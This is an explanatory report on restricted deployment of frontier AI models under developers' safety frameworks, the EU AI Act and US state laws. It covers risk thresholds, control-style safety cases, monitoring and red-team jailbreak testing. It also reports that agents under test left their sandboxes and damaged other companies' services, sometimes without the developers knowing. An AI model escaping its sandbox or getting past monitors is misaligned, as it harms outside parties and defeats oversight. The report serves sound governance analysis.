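# Restricted deployment as a mitigation in frontier safety frameworks and regulation

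## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and the steps between internal use and open release

Restricted deployment means making an AI model available to a limited set of people or organisations instead of the public. A developer may keep a model for its own staff, share it with a few partner companies, or open it to applicants who pass an identity check. Firms limit new products for reasons such as cost, unfinished features or a wish for early feedback, but the concern here is with models that could do serious harm and that the developer cannot yet show would be safe to release generally. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic gave only a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

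Developers' safety frameworks and legislation now both address restricted access to models. These rules raise three questions. Can a developer meet a risk threshold by restricting access, and so keep using a model it could not release? Do internal use and partner access count as deployment? What must a developer report about a restricted model, to whom and when?

### How a capability threshold works

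A frontier safety framework is a policy, published by a developer of the most capable current AI models, that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides whether to proceed. Anthropic published an early one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These frameworks were voluntary, but legislators have since adopted the approach. CSIS compared nine texts, including six US state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and the pledges companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and found that all nine call for a written framework, its publication, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk.

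Safety frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical, Anthropic uses labels such as CB-1 for chemical and biological weapons, and Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability levels". Safeguards are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm from a model, such as output filters, monitoring, limits on access and protection of the weights (the trained model's numerical parameters, which anyone with a copy can run).

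The Code of Practice sets out the procedure more fully than most companies had. If a developer suspects that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, it first tests the model with question sets, with specialists who try to extract dangerous help, and with human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it (CSET, 2025). The developer then compares the results with tiers it set beforehand. If the model has reached a tier that calls for stronger protection, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again, repeating this as needed. Someone with the authority then decides whether to go ahead.

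Because test results do not map neatly onto tiers, the Code calls for safety margins. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the margins must cover abilities that emerge only after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out what the model can do, and safeguards that users get around. Signatories must also set trigger points for further, lighter tests during a model's life, and wider user access can be one such trigger. A developer that moves a model from ten partners to ten thousand customers may therefore have to test it again even though the model is unchanged.

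Fixing the tiers in advance is useful because a company that has spent heavily on training a model is badly placed to decide, the week before launch, how much danger is too much. The protection is only partial, however. CSET also notes that each provider chooses its own acceptable level of risk, and in July 2025 it described acceptable risk thresholds across the industry as almost universally undefined. Developers can also amend their frameworks, though under the Code they must document and explain the change.

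### Capability and residual risk

A capability is what a competent person can get a model to do by trying hard. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards, and it depends as much on how the model is deployed as on the model itself. For example, a developer could give forty vetted laboratories access to a model through a monitored connection, with filters that block requests about pathogens, or it could post the same model's weights on a public website. The model's capabilities are identical in both cases, but a malicious person is far more likely to get useful help from it in the second.

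The risk of misuse depends roughly on how many people with bad intentions can reach the model, how much it would help them, how often the safeguards stop them, and how bad the result would be if they succeeded. Restricting access mainly reduces the first factor and does not change the second, which is what capability tests measure. Whether restricted access satisfies a framework's rule therefore depends largely on whether the rule concerns capability or residual risk. Limiting the user list may not satisfy a rule that requires specific protections for any model with a given ability, but it might satisfy one that allows a developer to proceed when the remaining risk is acceptable.

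The Code uses both capabilities and risk. CSET describes its tiers as based on capabilities, while artificialintelligenceact.eu says they can also be based on risk estimates or a model's behavioural tendencies. On either account, signatories may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. If they do not, restricting use is one of the corrective steps they can take.

This arithmetic applies less well to harm that a model causes by its own actions. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools and little supervision) can break into another company's server without a malicious user, even when the only people with access to the agent are the staff who run it inside the developer's own network.

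### The steps of access

Several steps lie between the first training run and a public download. Developers divide and name these steps differently, but the order below is common enough to serve as a scale.

| Step | Who can reach the model | What the developer can still see | What it can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | The team that builds the model, and automated test systems | Whatever it chooses to log | Everything |
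| Internal use | The developer's staff and its own automated agents | Whatever it chooses to log | Everything |
| Outside evaluators | Government institutes and independent testers | Queries on its own servers; much less if evaluators run a copy on their premises | Accounts at once; a copy held elsewhere only with the holder's cooperation |
| Partner access | Named organisations under contract | Usage, as far as the contract allows | Access for one partner or for all |
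| Vetted access | Any applicant who passes identity or use checks | Usage, tied to a checked identity | Individual accounts, or the programme |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up or pays, under ordinary terms | Usage, often with little knowledge of who the user is | Accounts, features, or the whole service |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy, and anyone they pass it to | Almost nothing | Future downloads from its own site, and no existing copy |

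The first two rows are generally the safest against misuse by outsiders, but the record of 2026 is worse for a model's own actions. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for AI, told reporters in Lisbon in November that agents under test had left their sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers run them) and caused damage on other companies' services. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as adding that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. This is a regulator's description, given while her officials were still reading the companies' answers, but it is a reason to take "whatever it chooses to log" literally, because a developer's control over a model at the early steps is limited by how well it monitors the model.

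Outside evaluators often need a more dangerous version of the model than customers get, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the underlying ability. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories of the Code therefore agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including variants with minimal safety restrictions, unless equally safe models are already available. The US federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

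A model can occupy several rows at once. A developer might sell a heavily filtered version to the public, offer a more permissive one to vetted security researchers, and run an unfiltered one in-house. The developer can also move a model back up the table by closing accounts or ending a programme, but only until it publishes the weights. After that, other people have copies that the developer cannot retrieve, even if ordered to. Governments can force a move too. In June 2026, according to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, for people who were not US citizens.

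The idea of staged release is older than the frameworks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text at scale. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model that November. This staging only delayed access, since each release put weights on the internet permanently. In 2022 Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, argued for what he called structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls who can use it and what they can do with it. Almost every middle row of the table is a form of structured access.

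### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 2024. Its rules for providers of general-purpose AI models are the most relevant to restricted deployment, especially the stricter rules for models with systemic risk. These are models whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm across the Union, currently those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to CSET's summary, Article 55 gives their providers four further duties: to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Most duties start when the provider places the model on the market, meaning first makes it available in the Union, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends this to some models that a company uses only in its own processes.

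These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on sale by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office may demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 93* text, the Commission may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so a regulator can seek restriction as a remedy even when the developer has not adopted it as a precaution.

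The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the autumn it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, but the Commission's spokesperson would confirm only the requests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* also quotes the spokesperson.

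The Act is loosely worded on how to assess and mitigate risk, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Providers can sign it voluntarily and show compliance by following it, while those that don't sign must show compliance some other way. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every provider of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimates that this chapter is relevant to perhaps 5 to 15 companies worldwide. It requires signatories to write a framework and, for each model, a Model Report that justifies to the AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable.

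Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The others include IBM, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. Counts elsewhere differ because an earlier version of the list had 28 names, but none of the eight since removed is a well-known frontier developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a post reproduced in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), it called other parts of the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and its copyright terms an overreach.

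Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainty and to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reported. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. The Act binds providers whether or not they have signed.

### The three state laws

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, but three states have passed their own. All three laws require large developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess their models for catastrophic risk and act to reduce it. They set a high threshold for catastrophe, which CSIS puts at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's systemic risks, by contrast, also include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

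California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the oldest of these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement SB 53 dropped. Under SB 53, developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a frontier model. Hiring outside assessors is optional, but developers must disclose whether they did.

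New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. An early draft would have required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition and settled on California's disclosure rule. Unlike SB 53, the Act does not protect whistleblowers.

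In 2026 Illinois approved SB 315, which requires developers to have third parties evaluate their models, a provision the other two states had dropped. All three laws face federal pressure. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has since asked Congress to override the ones it considers cumbersome.

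## Four ways that limiting access can count toward a risk threshold

A developer that keeps a dangerous model from the public may claim to have satisfied its risk threshold on any of four grounds. The threshold's duties may apply only once the model leaves the company. Limited access may itself be the safeguard the rule requires. Limiting access may reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. Or the rule may require the developer to limit access because its other safeguards fall short. Each ground needs different evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains wording close to all four, so citing it may not show which ground a developer means.

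### Exemption, required safeguard, risk reduction and fallback

The clauses in this part are invented examples. "High-capability" in them means any model that has reached a capability threshold.

An exemption comes from a clause such as *"Before releasing a High-capability model outside the company, the developer shall install safeguards against misuse."* The duty does not apply while only staff use the model. The developer has to prove only that nobody outside the company has access, and a list of accounts is enough to show this. No evidence about safety is needed, so a developer with poor security qualifies as easily as a careful one. Disputes under such a clause are about whether a contractor, a subsidiary, or a government institute that tests the model counts as "outside the company".

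Restriction can also be the required safeguard itself: *"A developer shall offer a High-capability model only to users whose identity and professional need it has verified."* The drafters of such a rule have already decided that verification is enough, so the developer has to show that it carries out the checks. An auditor could sample the files and check whether any rejected applicants got access. However, a company can follow the procedure perfectly and still give the wrong person access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers get, describes a scheme of this type. Most users get a model that blocks requests for proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations that someone can attack a software flaw), while authenticated researchers can make such requests. In addition to the identity check, the proposal calls for monitoring the trusted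 researchers, partly to catch stolen credentials.

A risk-reduction clause sets a limit and leaves the method open: *"A developer may deploy a High-capability model if the risk remaining after safeguards is below the limit in Annex A."* Restricting access is then one of several measures that count toward meeting the limit, and the developer has to prove much more. It must show that its vetting, account security and monitoring hold up against someone trying to get around them, and that the risks that restricting access does not reduce are small enough.

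A rule can make limited access the fallback: *"If the developer cannot show that its safeguards are adequate for general availability, it shall limit access until it can."* The developer has to record where the safeguards fell short, show that it can narrow access quickly, and say what evidence would let it widen access again. However, the clause does not require anyone to assess whether the limited deployment is safe. A stricter clause would make the developer repeat the risk assessment for the smaller group of users.

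Suppose a developer gives a model to forty partner companies after checking each one. The developer cannot claim the exemption, because the partners are outsiders. It complies with the required-safeguard clause if it checked the people who use the model as well as their employers. It complies with the fallback clause by not releasing the model more widely. Whether it complies with the risk-reduction clause depends on figures that this example does not include.

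Published thresholds often do not make clear which of these applies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that AI developers mostly express the risk they will accept as capability thresholds, which often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that industry thresholds often leave unclear whether they measure a model's raw capability or its capability combined with its surroundings. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, describes a clearer arrangement, in which crossing a capability threshold leads to a separate test of whether the developer can safely deploy the model with safeguards. Limiting access can help a developer pass this test, but it does not affect whether the model has crossed the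 threshold.

### Showing that restriction reduces risk enough

Developers and researchers increasingly present such proofs as safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause severe harm. That argument no longer works once the model reaches a capability threshold, and the developer then needs a control case, which rests on measures such as refusal training, monitoring and access restrictions. The paper treats protection of the weights separately, because someone who steals them can get around many of the other measures.

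*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer hires a red team, paid testers who try to get past the safeguards, and records how long they need to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. Whenever the system would have banned a tester's account, the developer adds time to that tester's total instead. To decide how much time to add, it has a different red team try to beat the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot try.

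The developer then turns these times into an estimate of yearly risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after investing time *t*. Safeguards lower *p(t)*, since an attacker who has to spend weeks bypassing them has less time for the rest of the attempt. The model's contribution to risk is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant, and the developer deploys only if this difference is below its threshold.

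The calculation treats identity checks as a delay and holds the number of attempts fixed. That suits a public service with some checks, but a vetted programme should keep most attackers out altogether. Its developer also needs to estimate the share of attackers who get in anyway by fraud, by borrowing someone's login or by already working for an approved organisation. A red team can test whether fraud works, but it is much harder to test whether an approved employee will pass access to a friend.

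Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but it is still useful for showing which assumptions the argument depends on. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests making such assumptions checkable by pairing each capability threshold with a measurable target for the safeguards. For vetted access, a hypothetical target might be that no more than one tester in fifty can open a second account within a month of a ban.

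The same safety case also covers the evidence for a fallback. Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens if someone finds a universal jailbreak, a single trick that makes the model answer any question as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time. It took that long because the simulated attackers needed weeks or months of help from the model. One month is too slow for harm that an attacker could cause in a few days, and the paper does not solve that problem.

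### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer limits total risk to 3 units of expected harm a year from three sources: misuse by users, theft of the weights, and harm that the model initiates itself. The weights stay on the developer's own servers in every case, so the risk of theft stays the same.

| Deployment | Misuse by users | Theft of the weights | Harm the model starts | Total |
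|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 10 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Vetted access | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Internal use | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Internal use with wider permissions | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 5.1 |

Vetted access cuts misuse by 95 per cent and internal use cuts it by 99 per cent, but both totals stay above the limit. Cutting misuse to zero would still leave 3 units, so tighter access alone cannot bring the total below the limit. The developer has to reduce the risks in the other columns. If it made theft half as likely, internal use would score 2.6 and vetted access 3.0. If it removed some of the model's tools and halved the harm the model might start, vetted access would score 2.5.

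The bottom row shows how restricting access can increase risk. Staff often give an internal model more freedom than it would have with a customer, such as access to source code or permission to run for days without supervision. If this raises the last term from 2 to 4, internal use scores 5.1 and is riskier than vetted access, even though fewer people can reach the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, therefore recommends that companies tie staff access and permitted uses to the results of their evaluations. It draws partly on the dual-control system for nuclear weapons.

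*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from bank regulation, scores a model by multiplying its training compute by one factor for autonomy and another for reach, meaning the share of users and systems it could affect. Because the factors are multiplied, a highly capable model in a sealed sandbox would score close to zero on account of its small reach. To prevent this, the proposal sets a minimum value for reach for any model above a capability threshold, so that the sandboxed model is "not treated as risk-free by construction". It also calls for recalculating the score whenever reach changes.

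Adding the three terms is also imperfect. They are not really independent, since a model that breaks out of its test environment might also expose its own weights, and no developer could measure them to one decimal place. But even without precise figures, restricting access is enough only if misuse by users makes up nearly all of the risk above the limit.

### Risk compared with what?

The example uses absolute risk, the total a model poses. Developers more often estimate marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The choice between absolute and marginal risk can change whether a restricted model meets a risk threshold, even if the model and its users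 stay the same.

Continuing with invented numbers, suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, so that nine-tenths of the harm from misuse and theft would happen anyway. The developer counts only the remaining tenth. Vetted access falls from 3.5 units to 0.05 + 0.1 + 2 = 2.15 and passes. General release falls from 13 to 3.1 and nearly passes. The developer's vetting is no better than before, and the rival's release has removed most of the reason for it.

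Williams and colleagues doubt that a developer can safely make such a deduction. Misuse stays at the same level only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both models together. The deduction makes even less sense for harm a model starts itself, which is why the example leaves that term at 2. They point out that if one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, two such models could double the chance.

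A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but the Frontier Model Forum objects that it could handicap careful developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum also concedes that a moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use. A claim that restricted access keeps marginal risk low is hard to assess without knowing the baseline.

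### Hard cases

**Access that widens week by week.** An exemption for internal use ends with the first outside user, however trustworthy, while a required-safeguard clause allows any number of users who pass the checks. A limit on residual risk allows some outside users but not an unlimited number, and a developer can cross it without noticing. In the invented example, suppose better security has cut the theft term to 0.5. Theft and harm the model starts then total 2.5, which leaves 0.5 for misuse. If 500 vetted accounts contribute 0.25 and the developer adds 100 accounts a week, each batch adds 0.05, and the sixth takes the total over 3.

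Real growth may not be so smooth. Clymer and colleagues warn that a larger pool of users will find more ways past the safeguards, and that people who mean no harm may publish those methods. They propose that the developer keep testing throughout deployment, forecast the risk a month ahead and act before it reaches the threshold. This works only while the developer can still withdraw access, so it cannot cover published weights, whose release *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls irreversible.

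**A partner whose access leaks.** Anthropic restricted its release of Mythos to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a few people in a private Discord chat were using the model on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. They reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg published its story. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

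A developer in this position might still comply with a required-safeguard clause, because it had checked every partner it approved. Under a risk-reduction clause, the leak is evidence that its estimate of misuse was too low. A list of 40 companies also doesn't show how many people have access. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across those companies probably had access, and that each addition made a leak more likely. He was estimating from outside, and one incident is not enough to establish a failure rate. Still, a developer that counts contracts instead of people will underestimate the risk of misuse.

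**A threshold defined by capability alone.** A hypothetical example is the rule that *"no developer shall build or operate a model that can design a new pathogen without expert help."* A developer that kept such a model in a locked room with two users would still break this rule. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a ceiling of this kind, above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access arrangement. Below it, organisations with a legitimate need could use powerful systems through structured access.

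OpenAI states that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". A developer whose rule concerns risk can therefore generally comply without making its model less capable, but one whose rule concerns capability would have to remove the ability, for instance by retraining the model, or stop using the model.

Access can also affect how developers measure capability. OpenAI adjusts its tests to the access it expects to give, and may include fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) if it plans to release the weights. The same model could therefore test below a threshold if OpenAI plans to keep it on its own servers, and above it if OpenAI plans to let anyone download and retrain it.

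## What developers' frameworks accept at misuse thresholds

Limited access can help a developer meet its own safety rules, but companies differ on how much weight they give it and what evidence they require. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the most explicit, because it lists trust in the users among the claims that can justify a release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all rewritten their rules at least once, so a rule in one version may be missing from the next.

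### OpenAI's High threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold when it gives a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known threat. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, and the help is measured against what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High when it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets.

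Before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". Its table of thresholds requires misuse safeguards "before external deployment" for biological and chemical capability, and "for external deployment" for cyber capability. The table therefore requires no misuse safeguards while only staff use a model with High biological capability, although OpenAI must still protect the weights. The exemption for internal use is narrower for cyber capability, where large-scale use by staff triggers safeguards against the model's own misconduct.

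The exemption covers only staff. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) already described deployment as releasing a technology for external impact. Version 2, from April 2025, sets no lighter standard for a small group of outsiders, so a programme for ten partners has to meet the same test as a public launch.

For each deployment, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each one to safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. Releasing a model only to a small group of known partners leaves fewer ways to list, so the evidence can be quite different, and OpenAI may be able to justify the smaller release with fewer safeguards.

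### Trust in users as a safeguard

OpenAI accepts three kinds of claim about malicious users. A "Robustness" claim is that users cannot get dangerous help because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. A "Usage Monitoring" claim is that the developer catches misusers before they do unacceptable harm. A "Trust-based Access" claim is that the people who gain access to the model "will not use it in a way that presents ..." of severe harm.

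OpenAI asks that "one or more" of these claims cover each plausible route to harm. Read literally, this means trust in the users could be enough for a given route, even if the model refuses nothing and nobody monitors its use.

Suggested measures for trust-based access include established customer relationships, identity checks, barriers that stop banned users from opening new accounts, and separate usage policies that give only trusted users the stronger capabilities. OpenAI also lists rate limits, control over fine-tuning, and "iterated deployment", meaning release to gradually wider groups.

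OpenAI suggests much less extensive tests for trust-based access than for robustness or monitoring. For robustness, it proposes automated and expert red-teaming that measures success against the resources spent, along with public bounties for jailbreaks. For monitoring, it proposes measuring detection rates, response times and how easily testers can create accounts unnoticed. For trust-based access, it proposes only iterated deployment with careful monitoring for abuse, which makes iterated deployment both the safeguard and the test of it. Early users who behave well provide some evidence about later ones, but a programme may have no recorded abuse because monitoring missed it, and the first serious case could be the catastrophe that OpenAI wants to prevent.

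For example, suppose OpenAI wants to give twelve vaccine laboratories a model with High biological capability that answers questions the public version refuses. The High standard applies because the laboratories are outside OpenAI, and OpenAI cannot rely on robustness because it has switched off the refusals. Trust-based access, supported by contracts and checks on each person, could address the risk that a scientist misuses the model. Vetting scientists would not stop a thief from using a stolen login, so OpenAI would also need account security and monitoring.

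If the programme then grew to three hundred laboratories, OpenAI would have to decide whether it had become large enough to need a new report. OpenAI's framework covers a significant change in deployment conditions that makes the existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are fine-tuning, published weights and important new features, but not growth in the number of users.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

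At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the model's capabilities, the Safeguards Report, and the risk already present from other companies' models. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient. If it finds them insufficient, it can propose "alternative deployment conditions", which could include a smaller release. This is close to the fallback ground, but stricter than the simple version of it, because the alternative must itself sufficiently minimise the risk.

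The group only advises. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept residual risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. Protection against a bad release decision therefore depends heavily on whether the board learns of the problem in time and is willing to overrule the chief executive.

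In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's own approach. The new document counts smaller incidents as severe harm, including any that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Its Tier 2 and Tier 3 for cyber, biological and chemical misuse closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

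OpenAI's second framework contains its clearest rule for reducing risk. The company chooses mitigations "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy", and does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. A restricted release can therefore need different mitigations from a public one, but the residual risk of either must stay within acceptable levels. OpenAI also treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, so a lack of evidence about capability counts against release.

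### The Critical threshold and the promised rewrite

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans", so keeping a model inside the company no longer avoids them. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, with tools and without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity across many hardened real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. In biology, a model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment.

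Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not define a Critical standard, and its appendix illustrates safeguards only for High. Under the framework's table, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve our Preparedness Framework" to bring safeguards together across training and deployment, without giving a date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was under way.

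OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber functions initially limited to testers. OpenAI released the model two days later under the existing thresholds. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI does not appear to have published version 3 of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

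Whether OpenAI complied with its own "halt" instruction depends on what counts as specifying a Critical standard. *Path to Astra* requires safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and describes protections against both. This could generously be read as the missing specification, but OpenAI published it for one model, in the same post in which it declared the model ready for release, so outsiders had no earlier standard to check the decision against.

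OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations. This is looser than version 2, which gives the group a role in every covered deployment, but the newer process also covers research stages that version 2 mostly left out.

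### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, required deployment safeguards robust to persistent attempts at misuse once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As an exception, Anthropic could give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, secure access, monitoring and log retention, gave equivalent assurance.

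Anthropic's "equivalent assurance" condition is clearer than any that OpenAI attaches to trust-based access. It allows a developer to replace filters with checks on users only if the checks protect equally well. The two are hard to compare because a red team can test filters much more easily than a vetted scientist's intentions.

Anthropic's 2024 policy had no cyber capability threshold that required safeguards. Anthropic committed to studying the subject and considering tiered access or phased release for models with advanced cyber skills. Under that version, restricting access to such a model was therefore a voluntary precaution and could not count as compliance with a cyber threshold.

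Anthropic rebuilt the policy in version 3, which took effect in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and relies on published Risk Reports that assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models. Restricted access fits most naturally there as one fact in an argument about overall risk, so version 3 comes closest to accepting it on the ground that it reduces risk.

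Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind could release a model past a critical capability level for misuse into general availability only after a corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. The rule applied to general availability, so DeepMind could still give trusted testers access before that decision. This exemption was wider than OpenAI's because it could cover outsiders as well as staff.

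When DeepMind announced the next version of its framework in September 2025, it described reviewing safety cases before external launches and extended reviews to some large-scale internal use. A launch to forty partners could well count as an external launch, even though it falls short of general availability. Because the two terms would give different answers for a restricted release, anyone citing the framework needs to check which one applies.

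### Meta's rule of 2025, and the briefer frameworks

Meta once had the simplest rule, set out in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. The framework sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk. Meta would not release a high-risk model. It would limit access to a core research team, protect the model against theft and work on mitigations until the risk fell to moderate. If a model was at critical risk and mitigation failed, Meta would stop development.

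Under Meta's high-risk rule, confinement was a fallback. It did not prove that the model was safe, and Meta still had to reduce the risk before release. The rule left no obvious place for vetted partners, since a model was either confined to a small team or mitigated enough to release. This may be partly because Meta was then publishing its models' weights, and identity checks are of little use once anyone can copy the model. Meta replaced the document containing this rule with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework in 2026, so the rule no longer shows what Meta requires.

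The xAI, Microsoft and Amazon frameworks covered restricted deployment in less detail. xAI's August 2025 framework allowed for limiting some functions to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. Microsoft's February 2025 framework listed phased release and trusted users among the possible mitigations for models with advanced capabilities. Amazon committed in February 2025 not to deploy a model past one of its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but left the choice of safeguards open. In all three, restriction is best understood as one possible way to reduce risk.

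### When a rival releases a similar model

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

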